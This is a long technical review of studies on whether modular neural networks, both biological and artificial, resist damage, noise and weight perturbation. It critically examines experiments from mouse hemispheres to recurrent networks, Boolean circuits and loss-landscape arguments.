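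Gating explains both parts of the result. While one hemisphere is silenced, the other still has a strong signal, so the silencing barely affects it. When the laser switches off, the silenced hemisphere has a weak signal, so the intact one can influence it strongly and restore the memory.

To test this directly, the researchers silenced one hemisphere late in the wait, using weaker light. They sorted the trials by the strength of the other hemisphere's signal just before the silencing. Strong signals lost less than weak ones, as gating predicts, though the statistical support is modest (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

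In sessions with stronger gating, the mice also chose correctly more often in undisturbed trials, so protection against silencing did not appear to reduce their accuracy.

### How much does the index build in?

The modularity index has the circularity problem, because part of its 0.71 correlation with recovery follows almost automatically from how the two are defined. The index measures how much of the memory survives in one hemisphere while the other is silenced, and recovery measures how much of the memory is present 0.7 seconds after the silencing ends. Chen and colleagues average recovery over both hemispheres, so half of the recovery score comes from the same hemisphere as the index. If that hemisphere loses the memory during the silencing, neither hemisphere has a copy from which to restore it.

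Other parts of the result don't follow from the definitions. The silenced hemisphere recovered about as fully as the intact one, but the intact hemisphere could have kept the memory without passing it back. The mice's choices are also a separate measurement, although they depend on the same neurons.

The gating model provides a better test because the researchers fitted it to undisturbed trials. The less a hemisphere with a strong signal was influenced by the other, the more of its memory it kept when the other went silent. Independence was measured before any damage, so using it to predict how well the network contains the damage isn't circular.

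The model also predicted recovery, but this prediction is not fully independent, because the predictor already includes much of what the modularity index measures. The researchers calculated the predictor by multiplying $\beta$ by the selectivity that remained in the intact hemisphere during the silencing.

The mouse data are also correlational. Modularity varied naturally between animals. Strain, sex and age did not explain the variation, but some other difference between the mice could have affected both modularity and recovery. The researchers used simulations to change modularity deliberately.

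### Two modules in a recurrent network

Chen and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units, split into two modules, on a simulated version of the task. Each module received the input and had to produce the answer through its own readout, so training always favoured two copies of the memory. They did not silence any units during training. Afterwards, they set every activation in one module to zero for the first 0.8 seconds of the wait.

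The networks withstood this when three conditions held:

- Modular initialization. The connections between modules started out weaker than those within modules.
- Modular training. Training adjusted the connections within each module while those between modules stayed fixed.
- Nonlinearity. The units used a function that flattens at large inputs, such as the S-shaped function tanh.

The flattening of tanh may explain how the gating appeared in these networks although nobody had built it in. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.07 at an input of 2, so a small extra signal from the other module has about 14 times less effect on a strongly driven unit than on a resting one. A module with a strong memory is therefore harder to disturb than one that has just been silent.

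Without the three conditions, some networks stored the memory as a pattern of activity that both modules had to sustain together. In one example, silencing one module made the whole network's activity collapse, even though training had required each module to give the answer. These simulations separate modularity from redundancy better than the mouse data do, because all the networks had two modules trained to give the same answer.

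However, the score used to compare the networks is again partly circular. Chen and colleagues' "robustness index" is the average of the modularity index and the silenced module's recovery, so two completely disconnected modules would score 0.5 for perfect modularity with no recovery. The highest scores came from nonlinear networks with modular training and moderately weak connections between the modules. As in Brummitt and colleagues' simulated power grids, some coupling was better than none, here because a silenced module needs a connection to another module to recover.

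### Damage to one side or both

Permanent brain damage produces a similar pattern. People who have lost one anterior temporal lobe, a region that supports knowledge of words and objects, usually do well on standard tests of that knowledge, but people with partial shrinkage of both lobes often do badly. The second group may simply have lost more tissue, so Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (2013), used a network model to compare one-sided and two-sided damage of equal size.

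Their network had two pools of hidden units, one for each hemisphere, and learned to link the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects. Connection density was 90% within each pool and 10% between them. The researchers removed connections at random, either from both pools or from one pool at twice the rate, and averaged the results over ten trained networks. Damage to both pools impaired picture naming and word-picture matching far more than damage to one. Even removing every connection of one pool had a fairly small effect, especially if the network could retrain a little afterwards.

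To explain this, Schapiro and colleagues analysed a simpler feedforward version. They compared the pattern of inputs that the hidden units receive from an object's name with the pattern they receive from its picture. The measure was the cosine, which is 1 if the two patterns are the same apart from their overall strength. Suppose that the cosine is 1 before the damage. If a fraction $R$ of a pool's incoming connections survives, the pool's own cosine falls to about $R$. But its signal also gets weaker, so it contributes less to the combined pattern. If fractions $R_L$ and $R_R$ survive on the left and right, the combined cosine is about

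$$\frac{R_L}{R_L+R_R}\,R_L+\frac{R_R}{R_L+R_R}\,R_R=\frac{R_L^2+R_R^2}{R_L+R_R}$$

The table applies this formula to equal amounts of damage.

| Share of all incoming connections removed | Cosine if all are from one side | Cosine if half are from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Damage to one side distorts the combined pattern most when about 59% of that side's connections are gone. Past that point, the intact side dominates, and the damaged side is too weak to distort the pattern much. But the cosine doesn't measure the total strength of the signal. A network with only one working pool is more vulnerable to noise, so its accuracy doesn't fully return to normal.

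This advantage of one-sided damage doesn't require modules, since it also appears in the feedforward version, where hidden units don't connect to each other and the two pools are only labels. Modules did matter when the researchers removed whole units instead of connections. In the feedforward network, it made no reliable difference whether the removed units came from one pool or both. In a larger recurrent network, where hidden units connected only to others in their own pool, removing units from one pool again did less harm than removing them from both.

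This happens because the surviving units in a damaged pool lose part of their usual input, which distorts their signals too. When connections are dense within pools and sparse or absent between them, most of this distortion stays in the damaged pool. This is good evidence that modules contain damage, but Schapiro and colleagues compared two locations of damage in the same kind of network, not a modular network with a monolithic one. When damage falls evenly on both pools, there is no intact pool for the division to protect.

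The explanation also depends on the damaged module's signals becoming weak. A faulty module that kept sending strong, wrong signals would keep its influence over the output.

### Units stuck on

Nande, Dubinkina and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior*, tested this kind of fault by forcing units on. Their network is a simplified model of the fruit fly, whose brain controls its body through only about 300 pairs of neurons. It has 100 input units (one for each behaviour), a small hidden layer, and 100 output units that represent motor neurons. Each behaviour must switch on a particular set of ten motor neurons and leave the rest off.

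In the fully modular version of the task, the behaviours form five groups of 20, and each group uses its own 20 motor neurons. Treated as a graph, this task has a Q of 0.8, the maximum for five equal modules. In the random version, a behaviour can use any ten of the 100 motor neurons, and Q is 0.18. These Q values measure the modularity of the task, but the networks trained on the modular task also developed modular weights.

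After training, Nande and colleagues forced one hidden unit on at a time and counted the behaviours that still came out correctly. The answer depended on how they matched the networks:

- With hidden layers of equal size, the networks with the modular task preserved more behaviours. The same was true when the researchers switched units off or forced two on at once.
- With the smallest hidden layer that could learn 98% of the behaviours, the ranking reversed. The modular task needed 13 hidden units, and about 40% of its behaviours survived the fault. The random task needed about 35 units, and 80% of its behaviours survived.

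The modular task needs fewer units because it is simpler. Picking ten motor neurons out of 20 takes about 17.5 bits, while picking ten out of 100 takes about 44. A small hidden layer is therefore enough, but each of its units contributes to more of the behaviours, so a single fault does more harm.

The same reasoning complicates the comparison at equal size. With 35 hidden units, the network for the modular task has 22 more than it needs, while the network for the random task needs all 35. The modular-task network's advantage may therefore come from redundancy as much as from modularity. Comparing the networks at twice their minimum sizes, for example, would help separate the two effects.

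With 13 hidden units, the modules do not contain the damage well. Nande and colleagues observe that the affected behaviours tend to belong to the same group, and in one example a single unit disrupted nearly a whole group. But each group has only 20 behaviours, so a fault confined to one group would leave at least 80% of all behaviours intact. Only about 40% survived, so the average fault changed about 60 behaviours, which must span at least three groups. The groups probably have to share hidden units because there are so few.

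The saving in units also depends on nearly perfect modularity. When two of each behaviour's ten motor neurons came from outside its group, the minimum size rose from 13 to 30 units, most of the way to the minimum for the random task. An animal or a chip with little room for connections could use a modular task to save units, but each fault would then do more harm.

### The wiring between modules

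How much a network's performance drops when it loses a module also depends on how the modules are connected. Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, built recurrent networks, each made of 10 to 32 subnetworks, most of which had 32 units. They trained the networks to classify small photographs that arrive one pixel at a time. Training adjusted only the connections between subnetworks and those to the input and output, so the connections inside each subnetwork kept their random starting values.

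The design guarantees that disturbances die away even after units are removed, so runaway activity cannot explain the damage in these experiments.

After training, Ennis and colleagues deleted one subnetwork at a time and tested the rest without retraining, much as an engineer might delete an expert from a language model. They compared several wiring patterns, including three for networks of 24 subnetworks:

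- A global workspace, named after a theory of human cognition. One central subnetwork connects to each of the other 23, which have no connections to one another. The intact network was 62.6% accurate, and it stayed above 50% after more than half of the deletions. Deleting the centre was ruinous.
- Half of all possible pairs, chosen at random. The intact network was more accurate, at 68.9%, but deletions generally hurt it much more. Nearly every subnetwork was essential for recognizing frogs, although horses survived most of the deletions.
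- All possible pairs. This network reached only 53.6% when intact, despite having the most trained weights, and was more sensitive to deletions than the half-connected one.

Part of the difference probably comes from how many connections each deletion removes. The fully connected network has 276 pairs of connected subnetworks, and deleting any subnetwork removes 23 of them, or 8%. In the global workspace, deleting an outer subnetwork removes one of the 23 pairs, or 4%, but deleting the centre removes them all. A random deletion hits the centre only one time in 24, but an attacker would always choose it, just as an attacker would choose the hubs in the graphs of Albert, Jeong and Barabási.

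Deleting even an outer subnetwork could do serious damage. In a larger version, with a 128-unit centre and 32 outer subnetworks, most deletions mainly affected one or two classes of picture. Deleting one subnetwork almost completely destroyed the network's ability to recognise horses but affected other classes much less. Two other outer subnetworks were important to the network as a whole.

Most wiring patterns had only one trained network, although three global workspace networks of the same size reached similar accuracy. All the networks consisted of subnetworks, so the experiment compares ways of connecting modules but does not show how a monolithic network would have performed.

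### Recovery after a cut

Living networks can also reorganize after damage. Sumi, Houben and colleagues (2025), in *Modular architecture confers robustness to damage and facilitates recovery*, grew about 10,000 rat neurons on a disc 6 millimetres wide. Parallel ridges on the disc guided the neurons' fibres, so neurons connected mostly along tracks and only weakly across them, making each track a module. The researchers then made a 4-millimetre cut across the tracks with a scalpel.

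The measure of activity was the number of network bursts, moments when more than a fifth of the culture was active at nearly the same time. Bursts became much rarer immediately after the cut, but after 24 hours their rate was near or above its original level. The groups of neurons that were active together had changed, so the culture had reorganized rather than simply returned to its earlier state.

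There were only four cultures, all of them modular, so this experiment shows that a modular culture can recover but not that modularity helped. To test whether it helps, Sumi and colleagues simulated networks of about 2,800 neurons that communicate by brief pulses, or spikes. They used 15 networks for each condition, with or without tracks, and cut them along the tracks or across them. A half cut was half as long as the network's diameter, and a full cut went from edge to edge. The table gives burst rates relative to uncut networks, where 1 means no loss.

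| Simulated network and cut | Immediately after the cut | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, half cut along the tracks | 0.60 | 1.04 after 2 hours |
| Modular, full cut along the tracks | 0.41 | 0.89 after 6 hours |
| Modular, half cut across the tracks | 0.27 | 0.98 after 6 hours |
| Modular, full cut across the tracks | 0.06 | 0.70 after 24 hours |
| Not modular, half cut | 0.27 | 0.75 after 24 hours |
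| Not modular, full cut | 0.09 | 0.51 after 24 hours |

Modular networks had no immediate advantage when the cut went across the tracks and through the modules. A half cut reduced the burst rate to 0.27 with or without modules. Cuts along the tracks did less harm because they mostly severed the sparse connections between modules. Structure and cut direction still mattered when the researchers removed equal numbers of connections, so the amount of damage doesn't fully explain the differences.

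The modular networks' advantage appeared during recovery. After a half cut across the tracks, they were back near normal within six hours, while the non-modular networks were still below normal after a day. But the results varied widely between networks. After a full cut, the modular networks' lead at 24 hours was 0.19, which is less than twice its standard error, so this difference could be due to chance.

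The simulated networks recovered with spike-timing-dependent plasticity but not without it. This rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. With the rule, the average connection strength hardly changed, but some connections grew stronger and others weaker across the whole network. Signals could again travel easily between distant neurons, and networks in which they travelled more easily had more bursts.

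Sumi and colleagues could not run the same test in the cultures, because blocking plasticity in living neurons also disturbs their ordinary activity. The cultures' recovery is consistent with the simulated mechanism, but other forms of plasticity may have contributed. The evidence for the effects of modularity and cut direction also comes only from the simulations.

Bursts are an imperfect measure of whether a network works. After a half cut along the tracks, the simulated networks had significantly more bursts at 24 hours than uncut ones. The researchers compare this increase to the epilepsy that can follow a brain injury. They therefore also tested whether the networks could still process information. They fed in recordings of one speaker saying "zero", "one" and "two", and trained a simple readout to identify the word from the activity of 5% of the neurons.

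Before any cut, accuracy was 66.2% in the modular networks and 69.8% in the non-modular ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Immediately after a half cut, accuracy fell to 62.2% in the non-modular networks but did not change much in the modular ones, whichever way the cut ran. After a full cut, accuracy fell to 58.0% in the non-modular networks. In the modular networks, it fell to 59.8% if the cut crossed the tracks but did not fall significantly if the cut ran along them. All the networks returned to their original accuracy within 24 hours.

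These differences are small, and the test used the same recordings as the training, so it doesn't show whether the networks could recognize new ones. The researchers also retrained the readout at every stage. When they left it unchanged, accuracy declined over time even in uncut networks, because plasticity kept changing the activity that the readout had been trained on.

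## Do modular networks tolerate noise in their weights and activity?

When one module is silenced, the others stay intact and can sometimes take over its function. Noise usually disturbs every module at once, so no intact module is left to compensate. Modularity can still help if it stops errors from spreading between modules or makes each output depend on fewer noisy signals.

### A growing chain of modules

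*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) compared modular and monolithic recurrent networks on a memory task called N-parity. The network receives a string of zeros and ones, one digit per time step, and at each step must output whether the last N digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. A larger N therefore requires a longer memory.

The monolithic networks had a single core of 20, 54, 91 or 128 units. Training began with N = 2. Once a network was more than 98% accurate, the researchers added a readout for N = 3 and retrained the whole core on both tasks. They continued adding tasks in this way.

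The modular networks instead gained a new module of 5, 10, 15 or 20 units, with its own readout, for each new N. Each module received the digits and the previous module's activity, so the modules formed a one-way chain. Each new module started as a copy of the previous one, and training changed only the newest module.

The researchers chose the sizes so that the two designs had similar numbers of trainable parameters at N = 30. At that value, a network with 15-unit modules has 29 modules and 435 units in total, while a monolithic network with about as many parameters has 91 units.

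To test robustness, they added random numbers to the trained weights $W$:

$$\widetilde W = W+\varepsilon\,\frac{\xi}{\lVert\xi\rVert}\,\lVert W\rVert$$

Here $\xi$ is a matrix of random numbers and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is again the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The size of the noise is a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the overall size of the weights. The researchers counted the tasks that each network still solved with more than 90% accuracy. The modular networks solved more tasks before the noise was added and tolerated a larger $\varepsilon$ before that number fell steeply. Only the networks with five-unit modules were less robust.

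The ranking reversed for noise in the units' time constants. A unit's time constant $\tau$ determines how slowly its activity $r$ changes:

$$r(t)=\Big(1-\frac1\tau\Big)\,r(t-1)+\frac1\tau\,f\big(\text{input at }t\big)$$

A unit keeps none of its previous activity when its time constant $\tau$ is 1, and three quarters of it when $\tau = 4$. Modular networks were more sensitive than monolithic ones to increases in $\tau$. This may be partly because the formula makes each increase proportional to $\tau$. Training drove the monolithic networks' time constants down to 1, the lowest value allowed, but left those of the modular networks almost unchanged. If the modular networks' values were larger, the same $\varepsilon$ added more to them.

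Errors spread only forward along the chain, so noise in the module for N = 20 can affect every later module but not the module for N = 10. In a monolithic core, by contrast, all the tasks share the same noisy connections. When Hamidi and colleagues disturbed the connections between modules, the later modules lost the most accuracy because they accumulated errors from all the earlier ones. Noise in the connections within modules did less harm.

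This experiment supports the claim that modularity protects against weight noise, but it doesn't isolate modularity as the cause. The modular networks also had more units, grew during training, and kept their earlier modules frozen. Each module had to solve only one task, while the monolithic core needed a single set of weights for all the tasks. Training all the modules together, without freezing any, would show how much of the advantage comes from the wiring. Copying was probably not essential, since modules that started from random weights learned only slightly more slowly, but that experiment didn't measure robustness.

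### Relative and absolute noise

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of chain in a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, with larger modules of 20, 40, 60 or 80 units. They copied the connections inside the first module into all the others and kept them fixed. They then trained only the readouts and the connections between modules, either directly or through a small second network that generated those connections.

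This time the noise was absolute:

$$\widetilde W=W+\varepsilon\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

$\Delta$ is again a matrix of random numbers, but the size of the noise no longer depends on the size of the weights. The researchers added this noise only to the connections between modules, in networks that had learned every task up to N = 40.

Networks with larger modules were more robust, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to greater redundancy. But the number of directly trained weights grows with the square of the module size, so 80-unit modules need about 16 times as many as 20-unit modules. Trained networks that used their parameters more efficiently tended to be less robust. The study included no monolithic networks, so it tested the effect of module size but not of having modules.

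The noise formula may also explain some of the benefit of larger modules, because $\varepsilon$ fixes the total size of the noise regardless of the number of weights. At $\varepsilon = 4.6$, each of the 400 weights between two 20-unit modules changes by about 0.23, while each of the 6,400 weights between two 80-unit modules changes by about 0.06. A unit in the larger module adds up four times as many noisy inputs, but independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in its total input is about half as large as in the smaller module if the units are equally active.

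In the 2024 study, which used relative noise, module size made little difference once modules had more than five units. The different noise formula could explain why the two studies disagree about module size, but they also tested different size ranges and disturbed different connections.

Measuring noise relative to the size of the weights, rather than in absolute terms, can reverse which of two networks ranks as more robust. Suppose network A has weights with an overall size of 10 and fails when the noise exceeds 3, while network B has weights with an overall size of 4 and fails when the noise exceeds 2. A tolerates more absolute noise (3 versus 2), but B tolerates more noise relative to its weights (50% versus 30%).

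Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how well they tolerate noise in their weights. In a chain of two connections with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, an input of 1 gives an output of $w_1w_2$. The output is 1 whether the weights are balanced ($w_1 = w_2 = 1$) or unbalanced ($w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 0.1$). Absolute noise of 0.1 on each weight causes a typical output error of 0.14 in the balanced chain and 1.0 in the unbalanced one. Relative noise of 10% causes an error of 0.14 in both.

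This is the rescaling problem that affects Q and n-cut. Relative noise avoids it when a whole layer is rescaled, but not when only some of the layer's units are, because the formula uses one overall size for the whole matrix. In a practical test, absolute noise suits a chip that adds the same electrical noise to every stored weight, and relative noise suits a chip whose errors grow with the stored value.

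The 2026 study also found that networks with the same modules and wiring can differ in robustness. With modules smaller than 60 units, generated connections withstood noise better than directly trained ones. The generated connections were highly repetitive. Two to four basic patterns could reconstruct 90% of their structure across modules, compared with 21 to 26 for the trained connections. Hamidi and colleagues chose absolute noise to disturb both kinds equally, since their weights differ in scale. But if the generated weights are larger, absolute noise disturbs them proportionally less, an advantage that relative noise would remove.

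### A reservoir with missing connections

Dai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Efficiency of a Modular Reservoir Network for Image Recognition*, disabled connections instead of altering their strength. They used a reservoir, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the readout, not the internal connections. The network had 1,488 spiking neurons in ten modules, with one-way connections between modules, and its task was to recognize handwritten digits.

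Disabling 20% of the connections reduced the modular network's accuracy by 18%, compared with 35% for a small-world reservoir. A small-world network has mostly local connections and a few long-range ones. The one tested here had 1,500 neurons and no separate modules. Dai and colleagues also report losses of 3% and 9% with "0.1%" of the connections disabled, but the levels they list are 0, 5, 10 and 20%, so "0.1%" may be a typo for 10%.

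The two reservoirs differed in other ways that could matter more than modularity:

- The modular network had more connections, about 12 per neuron compared with 8. After losing a fifth of them, it still had roughly 14,400, more than the 12,000 that the small-world network had before any damage.
- Its inputs had a special design that detected lines and circles. In the undamaged network, Dai and colleagues found that this design contributed most of the improvement in accuracy.
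- The results are learning curves, which suggests that the readout learned from a reservoir that was already damaged. If so, the test shows how well a readout can adapt, not how a trained network copes with a sudden fault.

A small-world reservoir with the same inputs and number of connections would have been a better control. Without one, the experiment is weak evidence for modularity.

### Noise that grows with activity

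Noise can also affect how modular a network becomes. Qian and colleagues studied this with their task of four unrelated functions, using feedforward networks with three hidden layers of 32 units. Each input was a random number between −2 and 2, and each output depended on one input only:

$$y_1=f_1(x_1),\quad y_2=f_2(x_2),\quad y_3=f_3(x_3),\quad y_4=f_4(x_4)$$

An ideal modular network would have four separate strands, one for each function. But a network can also solve the task by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them later, and ordinary training tends to produce these mixed solutions.

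During training, the researchers added random noise $\eta$ to the activity $h$ of every hidden unit. They varied how the noise depended on the activity:

$$\text{variance of }\eta=\sigma^2\,|h|^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0$, the noise is additive and equally strong in every unit. With $\alpha=1$, the variance is proportional to the activity, as in a Poisson process. With $\alpha=2$, the noise is multiplicative, so a unit that is twice as active has errors twice as large. Real neurons are closer to the last two cases, because their firing becomes more variable as it gets faster.

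Poisson and multiplicative noise produced networks with four clear modules, judged by the gap in their Laplacian eigenvalues, but additive noise did not. In smaller networks, stronger multiplicative noise made the modules clearer but increased the error on noise-free tests. The researchers used $\sigma=0.1$, near the point where these two effects balanced.

### From noise to a penalty

To explain the difference, Qian and colleagues calculated how much error the noise adds in a network with one hidden layer. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$, the noise adds $\sum_j W_{ij}\eta_j$ to that output. The noise in different units is independent, so the expected squared errors simply add up:

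$$\text{expected extra error}=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

With additive noise, $|h_j|^0=1$, so only the sum of the squared weights remains. Training with additive noise is therefore equivalent to weight decay, a standard penalty on that sum. Rotating the hidden units' signals into mixtures, and rotating the outgoing weights to match, leaves the sum unchanged, so weight decay does not favor separate signals over mixed ones.

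A small example shows how noise that grows with activity can make mixing costly. Suppose two hidden units must carry two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and neither unit can have negative activity. In the modular version, each unit holds one signal. In the mixed version, the units hold

$$h_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{\sqrt2}$$

The added 1 stops $h_2$ from going negative, and the output biases subtract it. The squared outgoing weights add up to 2 in both versions, so additive noise harms both equally. But the average of $h_1^2+h_2^2$ is 0.67 in the modular version and 1.17 in the mixed one, so multiplicative noise causes 75% more squared error in the mixed version.

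If the units could have negative activity, the added 1 would be unnecessary and both versions would average 0.67. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that multiplicative noise produced no modules when they trained a linear network without biases to copy its four inputs. They conclude that the nonlinearity and the biases are probably essential.

The formula for the extra error can also replace the noise during training. For deeper networks, the researchers added up the expression for each pair of neighbouring layers:

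$$L_{WA}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\big(W^{\ell}_{ij}\big)^2\,\big|h^{\ell}_j\big|^{\alpha}$$

Here $\ell$ numbers the layers. They call this the weighted-activity penalty. It ignores how errors spread through later layers, but adding it to the loss still produced modules without any noise, for both $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$, while weight decay did not.

A plain penalty on activity also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. The weighted version avoids this because it hardly penalizes units with small outgoing weights, so they can become useful again. Modules were less distinct in networks with S-shaped activation functions than in networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

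When the task required some mixing, the penalty confined the mixing to as few layers as possible. In one version, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the functions, and it mixed them in the first layer and kept four separate strands after that. In another, it had to combine two of the functions' outputs, and it kept all four strands separate until the last layer.

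The same calculation may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. Silencing a unit with probability $p$ creates an average squared error of $ph^2$, so dropout behaves like multiplicative noise. In Qian and colleagues' networks, silencing each unit 5% of the time was enough to make the connections modular. This explanation is compatible with Lange and colleagues' explanation that dropout encourages redundant units.

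### The price in data

The penalty works only with enough training data, and the amount needed rises exponentially with the number of separate inputs. To learn that $x_2$ has no effect on $y_1$, a network needs examples in which $x_2$ changes and the other inputs stay nearly the same. Such examples become rarer as the number of inputs grows.

Qian and colleagues estimate the required number of examples as

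$$N^*\sim\beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta x^*}\right)^{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs, $L$ is the range of each input, and $\Delta x^*$ is how close two examples must be for the functions between them to look like straight lines. The factor $\beta$ allows for extra examples to average out the remaining curvature. If $\beta$ is 2 and the range is four times $\Delta x^*$, two inputs need 64 examples, four need 2,048, and eight need about a million. Experiments with different numbers of inputs also showed exponential growth.

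A designer who knows that the task has separate parts can build the modules in from the start. Each module then learns a function of one input, so the number of examples does not need to grow with $D$.

### Are the modules responsible for the robustness?

Qian and colleagues trained one set of networks with the weighted-activity penalty and another with weight decay, using different amounts of data and no noise. They then tested both sets with multiplicative noise in the hidden units. With enough data, the networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty made smaller errors than those trained with weight decay. This advantage appeared at about the same amount of data as their modules did.

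The researchers attribute this advantage to cancellation. In a modular network, the first output depends only on $x_1$. A mixed network may compute

$$y_1=f_1(x_1)+g_1(x_2,x_3,x_4)$$

where the contributions to $g_1$ cancel, so that it is always zero without noise. Suppose two units both hold $x_2=1$ and connect to the first output with weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel exactly. If each unit's activity has an independent error of 10%, however, the output has a typical error of 0.71 from a signal that it should ignore altogether. Without those connections, the error would be zero.

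Cancelling unwanted signals doesn't always make a network less robust. The mixed code in the 40-unit example also cancels them, but multiplicative noise would damage both codes equally on average, because each mixed output averages over 40 units instead of ten.

The robustness test also has a confound. The penalty estimates the error that noise will cause, so training with it should make a network less sensitive to noise whether or not modules form. Qian and colleagues say they expected better performance under noise for this reason. Suppose an output needs a signal of 1. A single unit with an activity of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 1 to the multiplicative penalty. Four units that each hold the same signal, with outgoing weights of 0.25, contribute $4\times0.25^2=0.25$. The error from noise falls by the same factor, but the gain comes from redundancy rather than modularity.

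The test also favours the weighted-activity penalty because it used multiplicative noise, the kind from which the penalty was derived. Weight decay corresponds to additive noise, so a test with additive noise might have favoured the other networks.

Modules and robustness appeared together even though the penalty was present at every amount of data, which suggests a link between them. But networks trained on too few examples make large errors even without noise, which could hide a robustness advantage unrelated to modules. A more direct test would fix the wiring in advance, train both modular and monolithic networks with weight decay, and then add noise. Qian and colleagues trained networks with fixed modules using weight decay alone, but they tested how well the networks handled unfamiliar combinations of inputs rather than noise.

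### Circuits that evolve under noise

Qian and colleagues' work builds on *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023), a study of simulated evolution that used Boolean networks, in which every node is either 0 or 1. At each time step, a lookup table determines each node's next value from the values of a few other nodes. The researchers then flipped each node's value with a probability of about 1%.

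One task was to compute AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network received the two inputs once, at the start, and had to hold the answer until the researchers read it from an output node at a slightly unpredictable time. The researchers evolved the networks by starting with random ones, randomly changing their tables and connections, and keeping those that made the fewest mistakes.

The researchers ran 150 populations on AND and on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. More than 80% of the resulting networks gave wrong answers less often than a single node flipped, and the median network's error rate was almost ten times lower than the flip rate. These networks used error-correcting codes, which spread the answer over many nodes. In a typical AND network with eight nodes, every node had a different value for an answer of 0 than for an answer of 1. If noise flipped one node,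 the others restored it within a step or two.

This redundancy is an evolved form of fault-tolerant computation. John von Neumann developed the theory of such computation in the 1950s to show how unreliable parts can form a reliable machine. The single-task networks had little visible structure, so their redundancy is also evidence that a network can be protected without modules.

Redundancy also protected these networks from permanent changes. McCourt and colleagues altered entries in the tables of AND networks, then tested without noise whether the networks still computed AND. Networks with an error-correcting code were as likely to still work after three changes in a row as networks without one were after a single change. The researchers suggest that this tolerance helps evolution find better codes, because a network can accumulate several changes without failing.

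When the networks had to compute two separate ANDs at once with noise, they evolved into two groups with no connections between them, the most modular structure possible for this task. Without noise, and with all other settings the same, the connections looked random. When the two ANDs shared an input, the networks generally evolved two modules joined only by the connections needed to pass on that input.

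McCourt and colleagues propose that noise favours modules because an unnecessary connection gives errors another path to spread. If two modules each compute an AND and no connection joins them, a flipped node in one can't disturb the other. The researchers also expect noise to favour smaller networks, because every extra node is another place for an error to start. In one larger example, evolution removed many nodes that the computation didn't need. But correcting errors requires some redundancy, so noise should favour networks with enough spare nodes to do that and no idle ones.

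These results are good evidence that separation helps with this kind of task, because evolution rewarded only correct answers under noise, not modularity. They don't show how much of the robustness comes from separation, since each module also had its own error-correcting code. An experiment could test this by adding connections between the two modules while keeping their codes intact, and measuring how much the error rate rises. The networks were also tiny, and their tasks shared inputs but otherwise required no exchange of information, so the benefit may be smaller in networks whose modules must constantly exchange information.

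### Broad regions of low loss

Robustness to weight noise can also be described by the shape of the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every setting of the weights. If training ends in a broad region of low loss, the weights can change a lot before performance suffers.

Members of the AI Safety Camp project conjectured in 2022 that modular solutions tend to lie in broader regions than non-modular ones. In one of the posts that CallumMcDougall collected, they wrote that experiments with simple networks on a small pattern-recognition task seemed to support this. They gave no figures and asked others to repeat the test with different tasks and larger networks.

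A monolithic network can change internally in many ways while its outputs stay the same. This weakens the simplest argument for the conjecture that modularity makes networks more robust, which is that a module can change internally in many ways as long as its few outputs stay the same. Dividing a network into modules may even leave less freedom to change, because each module's outputs must now be right as well.

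*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful argument based on free directions, which are ways to change the weights without changing what the network computes. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2$ and the network starts at $w_1=0$, two other weights, $w_2$ and $w_3$, can take any values. Changing one doesn't affect how freely the other can change.

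Free directions can also interfere with each other. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$ and both weights start at 0, either can change alone without affecting the loss. But if both change by 1, the loss rises from 0 to 1, and if both change by 2, it rises to 16. Weight noise disturbs all the weights at once, so it exposes this interference.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that free directions in modules that don't interact can't interfere with each other, so the whole network has at least as much freedom as its modules combined. If a few signals pass between the modules, only changes that leave those signals intact are guaranteed not to interfere. Each additional signal adds a constraint, so weakly connected modules should have more freedom than strongly connected ones, all else being equal.

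The argument is heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out several gaps. It treats the connections between modules as fixed, although changing them might add free directions. A particular non-modular network may have more freedom than a modular one, and many tasks may have no modular solution with low loss.

Even if modular networks have more free directions, they may not be more robust to noise, because robustness also depends on how steeply the loss rises in the other directions. Suppose one network has a loss of $100w_1^2$ and a free second weight, while another has a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and no free direction. If noise moves each weight from 0 to 0.1, the loss rises by 1 in the first network and by 0.02 in the second.

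The rescaling problem also complicates any test of the conjecture. Sharpness is commonly measured by the trace of the Hessian, which sums the loss's curvature along each weight. Half the trace, multiplied by the variance of the noise, gives the expected rise in loss under small absolute noise. But Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network's symmetries can make any solution sharper or flatter without changing its loss (cited in Vardhan, 2026, *Flatness and Generalization*). In the chain of two connections, with squared error as the loss, the trace is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1.

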